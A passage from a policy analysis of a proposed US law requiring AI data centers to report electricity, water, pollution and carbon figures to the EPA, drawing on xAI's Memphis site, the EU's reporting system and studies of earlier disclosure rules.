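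Both groups of residents eventually got an answer, but only because someone had the time and money to pursue it. The bill would make operators report water use every year, which should avoid such disputes if the EPA publishes figures for each site. If companies can label those figures confidential business information, residents could end up in the same dispute with the EPA instead of with their city governments.

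### xAI's first data center in Memphis

Colossus, the data center that Elon Musk's AI company xAI opened in Memphis, Tennessee, in 2024, is among the most scrutinized. It occupies a former appliance factory near Boxtown, a historically Black neighborhood. The local grid couldn't immediately supply enough power, so xAI brought in gas turbines without an air permit. The county health department accepted that temporary turbines could operate for up to 364 days without a permit, but environmental lawyers disputed that reading of the rules.

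In January 2025 xAI applied for a permit for 15 turbines. The Southern Environmental Law Center, which later endorsed the bill, then photographed the site from a hired aircraft and counted 35 turbines, with a combined capacity of about 421 MW. The city's mayor said that only 15 were running. Thermal images taken in April showed 33 of them giving off heat. The county approved the permit for 15 turbines in July, and xAI said it was removing temporary ones as more grid power became available.

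During that first year, information about the site came from several sources and mostly described what xAI planned or had permission to do.

| Subject | What the public learned | Where it came from | What the bill would add |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid power | Approval for 150 MW | Tennessee Valley Authority, the regional power supplier | Electricity used over the year |
| Permitted turbines | 15, with 247 MW of capacity | County air permit | Electricity generated on site |
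| Turbines present | 35, of which 33 were hot in April 2025 | Aerial and thermal images | On-site generation, but not necessarily a count of turbines |
| Nitrogen oxides | A limit of 87 tons a year for the 15 permitted turbines; 1,200 to 2,000 tons a year possible from all 35 | County permit; law center's estimate | The operator's figure for actual pollution |
| Water | About 1 million gallons a day expected | City utility | Water used over the year |
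| PUE, noise and discarded hardware | No regular public figures | None | An annual figure or description |

The two nitrogen oxide figures differ so much partly because the permit required pollution controls, while the law center based its estimate on turbines without them. Neither figure measures what people nearby breathed. If the EPA required operators to use monitors or detailed fuel records, a report under the bill could give a better estimate of the site's emissions, but working out people's exposure would also require air monitoring in the neighborhood.

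Even if the bill had been in force when Colossus opened, it would not have revealed the turbines until xAI filed its first annual report, after residents had lived beside them for months. Its main benefit would have come later, when neighbors could compare the site's actual water use with the million gallons a day the utility expected, and its on-site generation with the 15 turbines in the permit.

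## Whether a data center's footprint can be measured and compared

Operators can measure some of the impacts on the bill's list with ordinary meters, but figures for others depend heavily on assumptions. Yearly electricity use, which any operator should know, is the easiest to measure, and "carbon intensity per task", which the bill doesn't define, is the hardest. For example, an imaginary site that draws an average of 80 MW, all from the grid, uses 80 MW × 8,760 hours = 700,800 MWh a year.

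### Electricity and water meters

Utilities already meter electricity for billing, so a site's yearly electricity total is the most reliable figure an operator could report. The EPA would mainly have to decide where operators should measure. A meter at the grid connection, for example, misses power from the site's own turbines. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1364* (2024), which sets the EU's reporting rules, requires operators to measure every supply of energy entering the data center, measure backup generation separately, and keep a record of their meters and measuring points for ten years. The EPA could copy these rules almost unchanged.

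Water is nearly as easy to measure, but "water use" can mean either intake or consumption. A site that takes in 100 million gallons and returns 70 million to the sewer consumes 30 million. The EU counts all the water that enters a site and asks operators to report drinking water separately. The US bill refers to consumption, so operators would also need to know how much water they discharge.

### PUE and WUE

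PUE is the ratio of a site's total energy use to its computing energy. At a PUE of 1.2, the imaginary site's computers use 700,800 ÷ 1.2 = 584,000 MWh, and cooling and other overheads use the remaining 116,800 MWh. The European Commission's *Assessment of the energy performance and sustainability of data centres in EU* (2025), a study by outside consultants, rates values below 1.2 as excellent and values from 1.2 to 1.5 as good.

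PUE does not reflect how much useful computing a site does. Suppose the operator installs new servers that do the same work with half the energy, 292,000 MWh, and the overheads fall to 80,000 MWh. The site's total electricity use falls by 47 percent, but its PUE rises from 1.2 to 1.27, so it would rank worse on PUE than before.

The bill's "performance per watt" item is meant to fill this gap, but AI equipment has no good common measure of performance. The EU asks operators to report their servers' computing capacity, measured with a standard test. The European Commission's study warned that this measure may be too vague and not capture the performance of servers built around graphics processors, the chips that do most AI work. Manufacturers' speed ratings are a poor substitute, because the same chip can be several times faster when it does less precise arithmetic.

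Water usage effectiveness (WUE) is the water used on site divided by the energy the computing equipment uses. At 0.5 liters per kilowatt-hour, a hypothetical site whose computing equipment uses 584 million kilowatt-hours a year would need 292 million liters of water, or about 77 million gallons. In WUE, a liter of drinking water in a desert counts the same as a liter of recycled water in a rainy region. WUE also leaves out the water that power plants use.

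Improving one ratio can make the other worse. Suppose the site switches to a dry cooling system that uses almost no water but raises its PUE to 1.3, which increases its electricity use by 58,400 MWh. The Berkeley researchers' national estimates imply that power plants consume about 4.5 liters of water for each kilowatt-hour that data centers use. At that rate, generating the extra electricity would consume about 265 million liters, nearly as much as the site saved. The switch could still be a good idea if water is scarcer in the town than near the power plants, but nobody could determine that from either ratio.

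The EU has run into this problem in designing public labels for data centers. The European Commission's March draft, *Annexes to the Delegated Act supplementing Directive (EU) 2023/1791* (2026), gives an A for a PUE of up to 1.15, a B for up to 1.25 and a C for up to 1.35. Dry cooling would move the imaginary site from a B to a C. MSP Channel's *Beware unintended consequences* describes an industry pact's complaint that the draft label ignores the links between the ratios and the differences in climate across Europe. The complaint is fair, but it is a reason to publish the underlying electricity and water totals alongside the ratios.

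### Air pollution from on-site generation

The most accurate way to measure nitrogen oxides from turbines and generators is with a continuous monitor in the exhaust stack. A cheaper method is to multiply the fuel burned by an emission factor, the typical amount of pollution per unit of fuel.

An operator that chose the wrong emission factor could understate its pollution several times over, even if its meter readings were correct. If 20 MW of the site's 80 MW came from its own gas turbines, they would generate 175,200 MWh a year. At a typical efficiency, the EPA's standard factors give about 280 tons of nitrogen oxides for turbines without pollution controls, but just under 90 tons for turbines with low-emission burners. Catalytic controls could cut the total much further. Backup diesel generators are harder to assess because they run briefly, often at low power, and rarely have monitors.

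Neighbors' exposure also depends on the wind, the height of the stacks and the distance to the nearest homes. Testing ten generators on the same still morning could produce a harmful peak in pollution that barely changes the annual figure. Because the bill covers "local" pollution, a site with its own turbines could look worse than one that buys its power from a distant coal plant.

### Carbon emissions

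The usual way to estimate emissions from grid electricity is to multiply the electricity used by a grid factor, the average emissions per MWh generated in an area. As *Accounting for AI Inference in Corporate GHG Inventories* (2026) notes, the EPA publishes these factors. The US average for 2022 in its eGRID database is about 823 pounds of carbon dioxide per MWh, or 0.373 metric tons. For the imaginary site, this gives 700,800 MWh × 0.373, or about 261,000 metric tons a year.

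A data center's emissions depend heavily on its location. In 2022, the emissions factor for electricity was about 0.125 tons per MWh in upstate New York and 0.62 in a region covering much of Missouri and Illinois. The same data center would cause about 88,000 tons of emissions in the first region and 435,000 in the second. Guidi and colleagues' study of large US data centers implies an average close to the second region's, about 0.63 tons per MWh.

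This approach is called location-based accounting. Companies often prefer market-based accounting, which credits them for clean power they have paid for. They may have a long-term contract with a wind farm, known as a power purchase agreement, or certificates for renewable power generated elsewhere. Under the Greenhouse Gas Protocol, the most widely used corporate standard, companies in markets with such contracts must report both figures.

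The difference can be large. In the EU's first round of reports, renewable energy covered 87 percent of data centers' energy use on paper. With the same coverage, the imaginary site would count emissions from only the other 13 percent. If it bought enough certificates to cover all its energy use, it could report zero emissions.

A stricter method matches clean power to the site's use hour by hour. If the operator buys as much solar power over the year as the site uses, annual accounting gives zero emissions. But if that solar power covers the site's demand for an average of only 10 hours a day, hourly accounting counts emissions for the other 14 hours.

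| Accounting method | Electricity counted as causing emissions | Carbon dioxide per year |
|---|---|---|
| Location-based | 700,800 MWh | about 261,000 tons |
| Hourly matching with solar power | 408,800 MWh | about 152,000 tons |
| Market-based, 87 percent covered | 91,104 MWh | about 34,000 tons |
| Market-based, fully covered | 0 MWh | 0 tons |

All four rows use the US average grid factor and describe the same building using the same amount of power. Under location-based accounting, a company gets no credit for financing a new wind farm in another region, but under market-based accounting it may get full credit for a certificate from an old hydroelectric dam that would have run anyway. European figures suggest that the second problem is serious. The European Commission's study found that certificates accounted for about 70 percent of the renewable energy that operators reported, purchase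 agreements for 29 percent, and on-site generation for only 0.2 percent. Renewable sources supplied about 45 percent of the EU's electricity, roughly half the share that data centers reported.

The US bill would require reporting of each data center's "resource mix" but doesn't specify whether that means the power on the local grid or the power the company has contracted to buy. The EPA should ask for both, with certificates listed separately from contracts that helped build new plants. Under either method, the operator would still have to count emissions from the site's own gas turbines, based on the fuel it burned.

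### Noise and electronic waste

Measuring noise takes only a sound meter, but comparing the results is difficult. Decibels are a logarithmic scale, so two identical chillers are only 3 decibels louder than one. Most noise rules also give less weight to low-pitched sounds, to which human ears are less sensitive. This weighting subtracts about 26 decibels at 63 hertz, a deep hum, so a site can meet its noise limit while the hum keeps people awake. A useful report would give levels at the nearest homes, by day and by night, with and without the backup generators running. A light reading at the property line may likewise be a poor measure of the glare in a nearby bedroom.

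Electronic waste is hard to measure because it is unclear what counts. An operator that removes 2,000 tons of equipment in a year, sells 1,500 tons for reuse, recycles 450 and sends 50 to a landfill could reasonably report 2,000, 500 or 50 tons of waste. The equipment it sold will eventually become waste too, perhaps in another country.

The bill's "full lifecycle" wording makes this harder still. Suppliers might not track waste for each product, and a model has no physical waste of its own, so someone would have to decide how to divide each server's waste among the models that ran on it. Reporting the weight of equipment that leaves the site, broken down by destination, would be less complete but much easier to check.

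### Carbon intensity per task

The simplest way to calculate carbon per task is to divide a site's emissions by the number of tasks it performs. If the imaginary site answered a trillion prompts a year, the location-based result would be about 0.26 grams of carbon dioxide per prompt. With market-based accounting and 87 percent coverage, it would be about 0.03 grams. If a quarter of the site's electricity went to training new models and the operator excluded that electricity's emissions, either figure would fall by a quarter.

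Researchers often use smaller units than a whole prompt. *Toward Sustainable Generative AI* (2025), a review of the field, gives a formula for energy per token (a word or part of a word). The formula multiplies the equipment's power by the time needed to produce an answer, then divides by the number of tokens. Converting the result to emissions requires an emissions factor for the region's grid. Tokens make answers of different lengths easier to compare, but a token from a large model can take far more energy than one from a small model, and one model may need many more tokens than another to solve the same problem.

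Two company disclosures show that such figures have little in common. Google's *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale* (2025) gives the details behind the company's Gemini estimate. Mistral, a French AI company, published a life-cycle study of its Mistral Large 2 model in July 2025.

| | Google | Mistral |
|---|---|---|
| Task | The median Gemini text prompt | A 400-token answer, roughly a page of text |
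| Emissions | 0.03 grams | 1.14 grams |
| Water | 0.26 milliliters | 45 milliliters |
| Training | Not included | Reported separately |

Mistral's emissions figure is 38 times Google's and its water figure is about 170 times Google's, but this does not show that Mistral's model is less efficient. Google reported the median prompt, which may produce an answer much shorter than a page. Google also used market-based emissions and counted only the water that cools its data centers, while a life-cycle study normally also counts water used to generate electricity and make the hardware.

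Google estimates that a prompt uses 0.24 watt-hours of energy, which would produce about 0.09 grams of carbon dioxide at the US average grid factor. That is three times the emissions Google published, even though its published figure also includes making the AI chips. The energy estimate depends on what is counted. Google included supporting processors, idle machines kept ready for busy periods, and cooling. Counting only the active AI chips would have given 0.10 watt-hours. Google's broader method is better, but a company using the narrower one could appear more than twice as efficient.

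Research since then has not solved the problem. *Energy Use of AI Inference, Efficiency Pathways, and Test-Time Scaling* (2025) found that public estimates of energy per query differed by more than a factor of ten. Small laboratory tests tend to overestimate energy use because commercial systems process many requests at once. Longer answers, however, increase the energy used per query.

*Token Arena* (2026), a benchmark that compares commercial AI services, models their energy use because its researchers can't take measurements inside the providers' data centers. Its formula multiplies a chip's rated power by an estimate of how busy the chip is and by the site's PUE, makes a further adjustment, and divides by the number of tokens produced each second. Only the provider knows how busy the chips actually are. Suppose a server's chips have a combined rating of 5,600 watts and produce 1,000 tokens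 a second at a site with a PUE of 1.2. Without the further adjustment, a million tokens would take 1.12 kilowatt-hours if the chips were 60 percent busy and 0.75 kilowatt-hours at 40 percent.

*Accounting for AI Inference*, written for companies that buy AI services, found that providers' disclosures contain no factor that outsiders can apply to another model or region. The US bill could help by making operators supply some of the missing data. But a single figure per task for a whole site would be misleading, because a site that handles short questions would look better than one that runs coding agents for hours. The EPA would get more useful information by asking operators how much electricity they use for training and how much for inference.

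### Europe's reporting system

The EU has required data centers to report since 2024, so its experience is the best available test of the easier items on the bill's list. The European Commission's regulation covers data centers with at least 500 kilowatts of installed computing equipment, about a hundredth of the US bill's threshold, whether or not they run AI. The first reports were due by September 15, 2024, and the second by May 15, 2025. Reports are now due every May.

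The reports go to a European database, either directly or through a national system. They cover total energy, computing energy, backup generation, water, reused heat, renewable energy, floor area, refrigerants, server and storage capacity, and data traffic. The database uses these figures to calculate PUE, WUE, an energy reuse factor (heat reused elsewhere divided by total energy), and a renewable energy factor (renewable energy divided by total energy).

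European operators do not have to report air pollution, noise, electronic waste or carbon per task, so Europe's results do not show whether operators could report these harder items on the US list.

The EU rules are clearer than the bill about who must report and what each report must cover. In a building with many tenants, the company that runs the space, power and cooling must report, and it can collect figures from its tenants anonymously. Each data center needs its own report, even if the same company runs several on one campus.

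### The first results

Only 770 data centers had reported by June 2025, nine months after the first deadline. The European Commission's study estimated that this was 35 percent of the EU's 2,199 data centers. That share is only a rough guide to compliance, because nobody knew how many sites were above the threshold, and some that reported were below it. Participation varied widely by country. In Germany, 335 of an estimated 456 sites reported, compared with 7 of 103 in Sweden, and six countries supplied no usable data.

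Many of the reports were poor. After checking whether the figures fell within plausible ranges, the consultants judged the data from about 77 percent of the participating data centers reliable. Some operators reported more energy than their equipment could use by running at full power for all 8,760 hours in a year. Experts who reviewed the average for backup generation considered it far from reality.

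The published averages also appear to contain errors. The average site reported 17 MW of computing equipment but only 15,457 MWh of computing energy, which implies it ran at about 10 percent of capacity. The median figures imply nearly 50 percent. A few operators may have entered their capacity in the wrong unit, which could explain much of the gap.

| Measure | EU average | Sites with usable data |
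|---|---|---|
| PUE | 1.36 | 681 |
| WUE | 0.58 liters per kilowatt-hour | 458 |
| Renewable energy factor | 0.87 | 584 |

The consultants weighted these averages by energy use, so large sites count for more. Sites above 10 MW had an average PUE of 1.21, compared with 1.64 for those between 500 kW and 1 MW. Only 55 sites in the larger group reported, so the results are weak evidence about the much bigger campuses the US bill would cover.

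The gaps had several causes. Countries had no complete register of data centers, so officials didn't know which operators to follow up with. Landlords often lacked information about their tenants' servers. The EU's online system did not check entries automatically. In a workshop poll, three quarters of the 71 respondents found reporting difficult or fairly difficult. According to Techzine's *New EU rules stall due to lack of data center data*, Simon Hinterholzer of the Borderstep Institute, which worked on the study, said the first report showed a significant gap between policy goals and the available data.

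The reporting work does not seem to have been overwhelming. In a separate survey with only about nine respondents, about 40 percent finished in under two hours and another 40 percent took more than eight. Many of the respondents were reporting for several sites.

### Secrecy and the 2026 revision

People in Europe still can't look up a local data center in the database. The European Commission publishes only combined figures on an online dashboard, and the 2024 regulation requires officials to keep all information about individual sites confidential. *How Big Tech wrote secrecy into EU law* (Schmidt and Joyner, 2026) traced this clause to nearly identical proposals from Microsoft and DigitalEurope, a lobby group whose members include Amazon, Google and Meta. The Commission replied that confidentiality had always been part of its plan. Microsoft said it supported greater transparency while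 protecting confidential business information.

Sources close to the Commission told the reporters that officials feared operators would stop reporting if their figures became public. This is a weak reason for the clause, since most data centers appear not to have reported even when promised secrecy. Ten legal scholars said the clause could violate EU transparency rules or the Aarhus Convention, a treaty that gives people access to environmental information. One of them, Kristina Irion of the University of Amsterdam, argued that officials should decide case by case which information to protect.

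In May 2026, 35 members of the European Parliament asked the Commission to delete the clause (Joyner and Schmidt, 2026, *MEPs demand Commission scrap ‘unlawful’ secrecy on data centre environmental footprint*). In September, the investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports filed a complaint under the convention (Stanciuc, 2026, *Complaint accuses EU of hiding data centres’ energy and water use*).

The Commission was already revising the system. Its March draft, *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) …/… of XXX supplementing Directive (EU) 2023/1791* (2026), would give every reporting data center a public label. Linklaters, a law firm, explains that the label grades PUE and WUE from A to G. The draft would also drop the data traffic questions and add automatic checks that warn operators about likely mistakes. Developers could volunteer expected figures for a planned site, then report actual figures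 once it opened. A later review would consider outside audits. The Uptime Institute objected in *Draft EED delegated regulation sidesteps critical issues* (2026) that the scheme still leaves out the efficiency of the computing equipment.

The Commission adopted its final version on September 21, 2026, and the European Parliament and the national governments then had two months to object. The Brussels Times' *EU eyes tighter control on data centre power as demand surges* (2026) reported that the first labels should appear in 2027. In *Write to MEPs* (2026), the campaign group WeMove urged members of Parliament to object because the final version kept the secrecy clause. The labels will give the public more information about individual sites than it has now, but a site with a good grade can still use a very large amount of water.

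### What the EPA could learn from Europe

Some of Europe's difficulties would be smaller in the United States. The bill would cover a few hundred large sites at most, run by companies that can afford good meters and specialist staff. The EPA could compile a list of these sites from permits and commercial databases before the first reports were due, and use it to identify companies that failed to file.

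Other difficulties would be just as serious, but Europe's rules on rented buildings and on separate reports for each site could fill two gaps in the bill. The EPA should also test its forms on a few operators, require standard units, and have its software reject impossible entries.

Europe's results also suggest a sensible order for introducing the requirements. Electricity, water, on-site generation and fuel use could come first, because operators can measure them and the EPA can check them against utility bills and permits. The agency could calculate PUE and WUE from the same data with almost no extra work. Operators would need detailed instructions on noise and electronic waste to make their reports comparable. Carbon per task should wait until the NIST consortium agrees on what a task is, and even then it would be better for tracking one service over time than for ranking data centers.

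## Whether compulsory disclosure changes what companies do

Because the 2026 bill sets no environmental limits, it can help only if the reports lead someone to act. Similar rules have usually had some effect. Three of the main studies of greenhouse gas reporting in the United States and Britain found improvements of 7 or 8 percent, and a US rule on drinking water had a larger effect. But one of the three studies measured pollution per unit of output, which can fall while total pollution rises. This difference matters a great deal for AI because the industry is growing so fast.

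### How reports could lead to change

Residents can use a report to complain to the operator, oppose its next permit or go to court. They need figures for the local site, not just a company-wide total, and something to compare those figures with, such as the town's water supply or the developer's original estimate. Since only operating sites would report, residents would have the most influence when an owner wanted to expand or build in another town.

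Investors need company totals and a reason to think those totals affect profits. *Governance Externalities of Climate Related Disclosures* cites an estimate that a company's market value falls by $212,000 for every additional thousand metric tons of carbon emissions it discloses. At that rate, the 261,000 tons a year calculated earlier for an 80 MW data center would reduce its owner's market value by about $55 million. That would be significant for a small company, but it is less than 0.01 percent of the value of a trillion-dollar one.

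Companies can learn from their competitors' reports. An engineer who sees that a competitor cools a similar building with half the water knows a large saving is possible. But the engineer needs to know the competitor's equipment and workload, not just its totals, and companies are especially keen to keep those details secret.

Reporting can also draw managers' attention to waste that nobody had measured, even if the public never sees the figures. Operators already watch their electricity bills closely, so reporting is more likely to help with water, noise and discarded hardware than with electricity use.

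Finally, lawmakers can use the reported figures to set limits, and companies may cut their pollution early in the hope of avoiding them. For this to work, lawmakers would need reliable totals, and companies would have to see limits as a real possibility.

### How researchers estimate the effect

Pollution can fall after a reporting rule begins for reasons that have nothing to do with the rule, such as a recession or cheaper natural gas. Many researchers therefore use a method called difference-in-differences. They compare the change at sites that must report with the change over the same period at similar sites that don't have to. Here is an imaginary example:

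| | Average emissions before the rule | Average emissions after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sites that must report | 100 tons | 88 tons | −12 tons |
| Similar sites that don't have to | 100 tons | 95 tons | −5 tons |

Emissions fell by 12 tons at the sites covered by the rule and by 5 tons at the other sites. The difference-in-differences estimate of the rule's effect is therefore a fall of 7 tons, whereas a simple before-and-after comparison would give 12. The method assumes that emissions in both groups would have changed equally without the rule. Researchers can check whether they changed by similar amounts in earlier years, but can't prove that this would have continued.

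### The Toxics Release Inventory

Congress created the Toxics Release Inventory in 1986, two years after a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Factories and certain other industrial sites with at least ten employees must report how much of each listed chemical they release every year. They generally must report a chemical if they make or process more than 25,000 pounds of it, or use more than 10,000 pounds in other ways. The EPA publishes the figures for each site, but the inventory does not limit releases.

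EPA figures show that reported releases of the original chemicals fell by nearly half between 1988 and 1999. In *Greenhouse Gas Disclosure and Emissions Benchmarking*, Tomar (2023) calls the inventory perhaps the most studied pollution disclosure rule and notes that earlier researchers credited it with a dramatic decline. But nobody had collected comparable figures before the law, so researchers can't easily separate the law's effect from other causes. Congress also tightened the Clean Air Act in 1990, and the EPA persuaded many companies to cut certain chemicals voluntarily.

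Part of the reported decline did not reflect a real fall in releases. Suppose a factory processes 26,000 pounds of a solvent and releases 2,000 pounds of it. If it processes 24,000 pounds the next year, it falls below the reporting threshold, and its 2,000 pounds disappear from the inventory even though its releases have barely changed. Lori Bennear, an environmental economist, estimated in 2008 that this effect could explain up to 40 percent of the reported decline in Massachusetts. In a 2006 study, Scott de Marchi and James Hamilton compared companies' reports with readings from EPA air monitors and found that large reported falls did not always match the measured concentrations.

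The inventory did put pressure on companies. In an earlier study, Hamilton found that publicly traded companies in the first inventory lost an average of $4.1 million in stock-market value on the day the EPA released it in 1989. Shameek Konar and Mark Cohen later found that the companies whose shares fell most then cut their reported releases more than others in their industries. According to Tomar, journalists and environmentalists focused on the worst performers.

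The 2026 bill would avoid much of this threshold problem, because a 60 MW data center would stay in the figures even after a year of low activity. New estimation methods could still make reported impacts appear to fall when they had not, especially for noise, electronic waste and on-site pollution.

### The Greenhouse Gas Reporting Program

The closest precedent for the bill is the EPA's Greenhouse Gas Reporting Program. Since 2010, the program has required most industrial sites that emit at least 25,000 metric tons of greenhouse gases a year to report their emissions. The EPA publishes each site's figures, but the program does not require reductions. In 2025, the agency proposed eliminating most of the program.

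Tomar compared emissions from US industrial sites, excluding power plants, with those from Canadian sites between 2010 and 2013. The Canadian sites' emissions were already public. After the EPA first published its data in January 2012, emissions at the US sites fell by 7.9 percent relative to the Canadian ones. The result depends on Canada being a good comparison, and only about a tenth of the observations were Canadian. The US shale gas boom could also have contributed to the fall by helping American factories switch to cleaner fuel, although Tomar adjusted for regional gas prices.

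The US sites started measuring their emissions two years before the figures became public, so Tomar could test whether measurement alone reduced emissions. It did not seem to, as emissions did not fall significantly while only the EPA had the data. However, the estimate was too imprecise to rule out a reduction of up to 3 percent.

Tomar's best-supported explanation is that companies compared themselves with rivals. Sites that the published data showed to be dirtier than their local competitors cut emissions more in 2012. The 2010 figures, already public, predicted those cuts, but the 2011 figures, which the EPA had not yet released, did not. This suggests that managers were responding to what they could read about other companies. The gap between high and low emitters in the same industry also narrowed by 20 to 31 percent, depending on the measure.

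The prospect of regulation seems to have mattered too. Sites in states whose senators supported climate bills cut their emissions by about 5 percent more than other US sites. Tomar found no strong evidence of pressure from investors, customers or the general public. When the EPA proposed the program, it received 766 letters about the largest category of emissions, none of them from investors. The greenhouse gas section of the EPA's main database received only about 100,000 page views in seven and a half years, though other people may have used the agency's simpler online map. Disclosure can still change what companies do if its small audience includes engineers at rival companies.

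Yang, Muller and Liang (2021), in *The Real Effects of Mandatory CSR Disclosure on Emissions*, studied the power plants that Tomar left out, tracking 2,055 coal, oil and gas plants from 2004 to 2018. Carbon dioxide per megawatt-hour fell by about 7 percent at plants in the program relative to other plants, with estimates ranging from 4 to 10 percent depending on the method of calculation. Most of these plants' emissions were already public in a less convenient form, so the study mainly measures the effect of making figures easier to find.

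The fall was in emissions per unit of electricity, so a plant's total emissions could still rise. A plant that cut its rate by 7 percent but generated 10 percent more electricity would emit about 2 percent more. Some plants cut their rates by switching from coal or oil to gas, and Yang and colleagues acknowledge that cheap gas may have contributed. The effect was larger at plants owned by companies in the S&P 500 stock index, which suggests that investors put some pressure on those companies.

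The same study points to a risk of reporting thresholds, which exempt smaller plants. Some companies owned both exempt plants and plants that had to report. Emission rates at their exempt plants rose by 25 to 56 percent, but the researchers found no significant change across the companies as a whole. They concluded that companies had moved emissions to the exempt plants.

This evidence is weaker than the result for individual plants. It comes from only 407 yearly company observations, very few of them from the comparison group, companies with no reporting plants. Small plants often run only when demand is high, so their emission rates can change sharply for reasons unrelated to reporting. The company-wide estimate was also too imprecise to rule out a small overall fall. Companies could plausibly respond to a reporting threshold by shifting emissions to plants that do not have to report, but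 the study does not show how common this is.

*Under Pressure?* (Bauckloh, Klein and colleagues, 2022) looked for such shifts in the total direct emissions of 1,454 US companies between 2007 and 2016. Companies with sites in the program reduced their emissions per dollar of assets by about 18.5 percent beyond the improvement at other companies. But their total emissions fell by less than those of the other companies, which fell by about 43 percent. The paper reports a fall of about 15 percent for companies in the program, though combining its estimates correctly gives about 27 percent.

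The study is poor evidence that reporting slowed the reductions. It compared a group containing many oil, chemical and power companies with one containing many retailers and technology companies, and it used estimates for companies that had not disclosed their emissions. It does show how misleading a ratio can be. For example, an AI company that bought billions of dollars' worth of new chips would reduce its emissions per dollar of assets even if its total emissions rose.

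Other disclosure rules have had little or no effect on some companies. Yang and colleagues cite a 2013 study by Daniel Matisoff, which found that state greenhouse gas reporting rules did not improve power plants' performance. They also cite research on laws that made electricity companies disclose their fuel mix. It found that the cleaner companies became cleaner, but the dirtier ones changed little.

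### Carbon reporting by British companies

In 2013 Britain began requiring companies listed on major stock exchanges to publish their greenhouse gas emissions in their annual reports. *The impact of carbon disclosure mandates on emissions and financial operating performance* (Downar, Ernstberger and colleagues, 2021) compared 24 of these companies with just over 100 listed companies elsewhere in Europe between 2009 and 2018. The British companies' emissions fell by about 8 percent relative to the others. Their gross margins (the share of sales revenue left after production costs) did not change significantly, so the reductions do not seem to have been very expensive.

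The emissions data are better than in most such studies because outside verifiers checked them before and after the rule. The main weakness is the small number of British companies. Anything else that affected British industry after 2013 could also distort the result, and the study could not detect emissions that companies had moved outside Europe. All the companies had sites in the EU's carbon market, which already gave them a financial reason to cut emissions, so the same rule might achieve less where companies don't have to pay to pollute.

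As with US power plants, anyone could already look up each site's emissions. The British rule required companies to add them together and report the total to shareholders. Companies with many sites, several lines of business and more emissions abroad made smaller cuts, which is discouraging because the Act is aimed partly at multinational technology companies.

Tan, Luo and Su studied other countries in a more recent paper, *Mandatory GHG Disclosure and Corporate Emissions*. They found that compulsory reporting reduced companies' own emissions, those from the energy they bought, and those of their suppliers and customers. The effect depended partly on national culture.

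### Drinking water and city buildings

Some of the largest effects come from a US rule on drinking water. Since 1999, local water suppliers have had to produce an annual report for customers on contaminants and any violations of federal standards. Bennear and Olmstead explain in *Information Disclosure and Drinking Water Quality* that suppliers serving at least 10,000 people had to mail the report, while smaller ones only had to make it available. In their research paper, *The impacts of the "right to know"*, they studied 517 Massachusetts water systems from 1990 to 2003. Mailing the reports reduced violations by 30 to 44 percent at the larger suppliers, which had averaged about one violation every two years. The most serious health violations fell by 40 to 57 percent.

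Baker, Bennear and Olmstead (2022), in *Does Information Disclosure Reduce Drinking Water Violations in the United States?*, found a similar effect nationwide. Violations of health standards fell by about 33 percent, and the improvement lasted at least four years. Having to produce a report mattered more than how suppliers distributed it. The main weakness is the violation data, since government auditors estimated that states correctly reported only 76 percent of health violations to the EPA. Some suppliers may also have timed their water tests to avoid finding violations, which Baker and colleagues could not check.

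The reasons for the improvement are unclear. Bennear and Olmstead first suspected political pressure, because customers can't easily switch to another water supplier. The national study found no sign that suppliers responded differently depending on their customers' politics, income or race. Baker and colleagues therefore thought it more likely that preparing the reports had led suppliers to improve their procedures.

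The results probably overstate what the AI bill could achieve. A drinking-water violation means a supplier has broken a legal standard, so customers can recognize it as a failure and regulators can act on it. By contrast, a data center that reports using 100 million gallons of water may not have broken any rule.

City laws on energy use are a closer match in this respect, because many of them require owners of large buildings to publish their energy use but don't limit it. Ting Meng, David Hsu and Albert Han estimated in 2017 that New York's law reduced buildings' energy use per square foot by 6 percent after three years and 14 percent after four. The city was also introducing compulsory energy audits and phasing out the dirtiest heating oils, which could explain some of the fall. In a 2015 study of office buildings in four cities, Karen Palmer and Margaret Walls found that disclosure laws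 reduced spending on utilities by about 3 percent. Their data came from properties owned by large investors, whose managers may respond more readily than other landlords do.

An office building's floor area stays the same once it is finished, so using less energy per square foot normally reduces its total use. But a data center can use the power it saves to run more computers, so its total use may not fall.

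### How far the results carry over to data centers

Suppose an 80 MW data center is using all the power its grid connection can supply. Better cooling reduces its PUE from 1.3 to 1.2, which leaves enough power for about 5 MW of additional computing equipment. If the operator installs that equipment, the site does more work and its efficiency figures improve, but it still draws 80 MW.

The same thing can happen across a company. If its computing work grows by 50 percent and the energy used per unit of work falls by 8 percent, its total energy use rises by 38 percent. If disclosure reduced US data centers' electricity use in 2030 to 8 percent below the Berkeley researchers' central forecast, the total would still be more than triple the 2024 level. That reduction would save about 52 TWh, a year's electricity for 4.8 million average US households. The bill's effect would be smaller because it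 leaves out many data centers, and few of the studies measured electricity use.

Fast growth could also make disclosure more effective. A company that plans to open twenty more data centers can choose different cooling systems or generators before it builds them, which is much cheaper than replacing equipment later. It will also need permits and public support in many places, and a bad report from one town could make these harder to get in the next. A bad report would matter less to the owner of an old factory who has no plans to expand.

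The evidence is most relevant to gas turbines and other on-site generation. The main greenhouse gas studies measured emissions from fuel burned at companies' own sites, whereas most data centers' emissions come mainly from the electricity they buy. An operator embarrassed by its reported pollution could install better controls on its turbines, or it could buy power from a separately owned gas plant next door. The plant's pollution might then be missing from the operator's report, although people nearby would still breathe it.

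Operators might similarly spread their work among small sites in different towns to stay under the 50 MW threshold and avoid reporting. This would be expensive for companies training large models, because training requires thousands of chips working closely together. It would be easier for inference, which companies can divide among many locations.

The bill is more likely to reduce water use and on-site pollution than total electricity use. Companies can often cut the first two without running fewer computers, and residents have strong reasons to press them to do so. Much would depend on whether the EPA published figures for each site, because otherwise companies couldn't learn from their rivals' reports.

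## Whether the EPA could run and enforce the system

The EPA has the experience to run the reporting system in the 2026 bill. It already collects, checks and publishes greenhouse gas reports from about 8,200 facilities and suppliers, while the bill would cover a few hundred data centers. But the agency's current leaders want to end most of the greenhouse gas reporting program. The bill also gives them so much discretion over deadlines, secrecy and penalties that they could let the new system fail without clearly breaking the law.

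### How the Greenhouse Gas Reporting Program works

Companies in the program file through a website that tests their figures as they enter them. EPA's *Greenhouse Gas Reporting Program Report Verification* (2017) describes thousands of automatic checks. Companies can ignore most of the warnings, but they can't file until they fix critical errors, such as a required field left blank. They must then certify that the report is true, accurate and complete.

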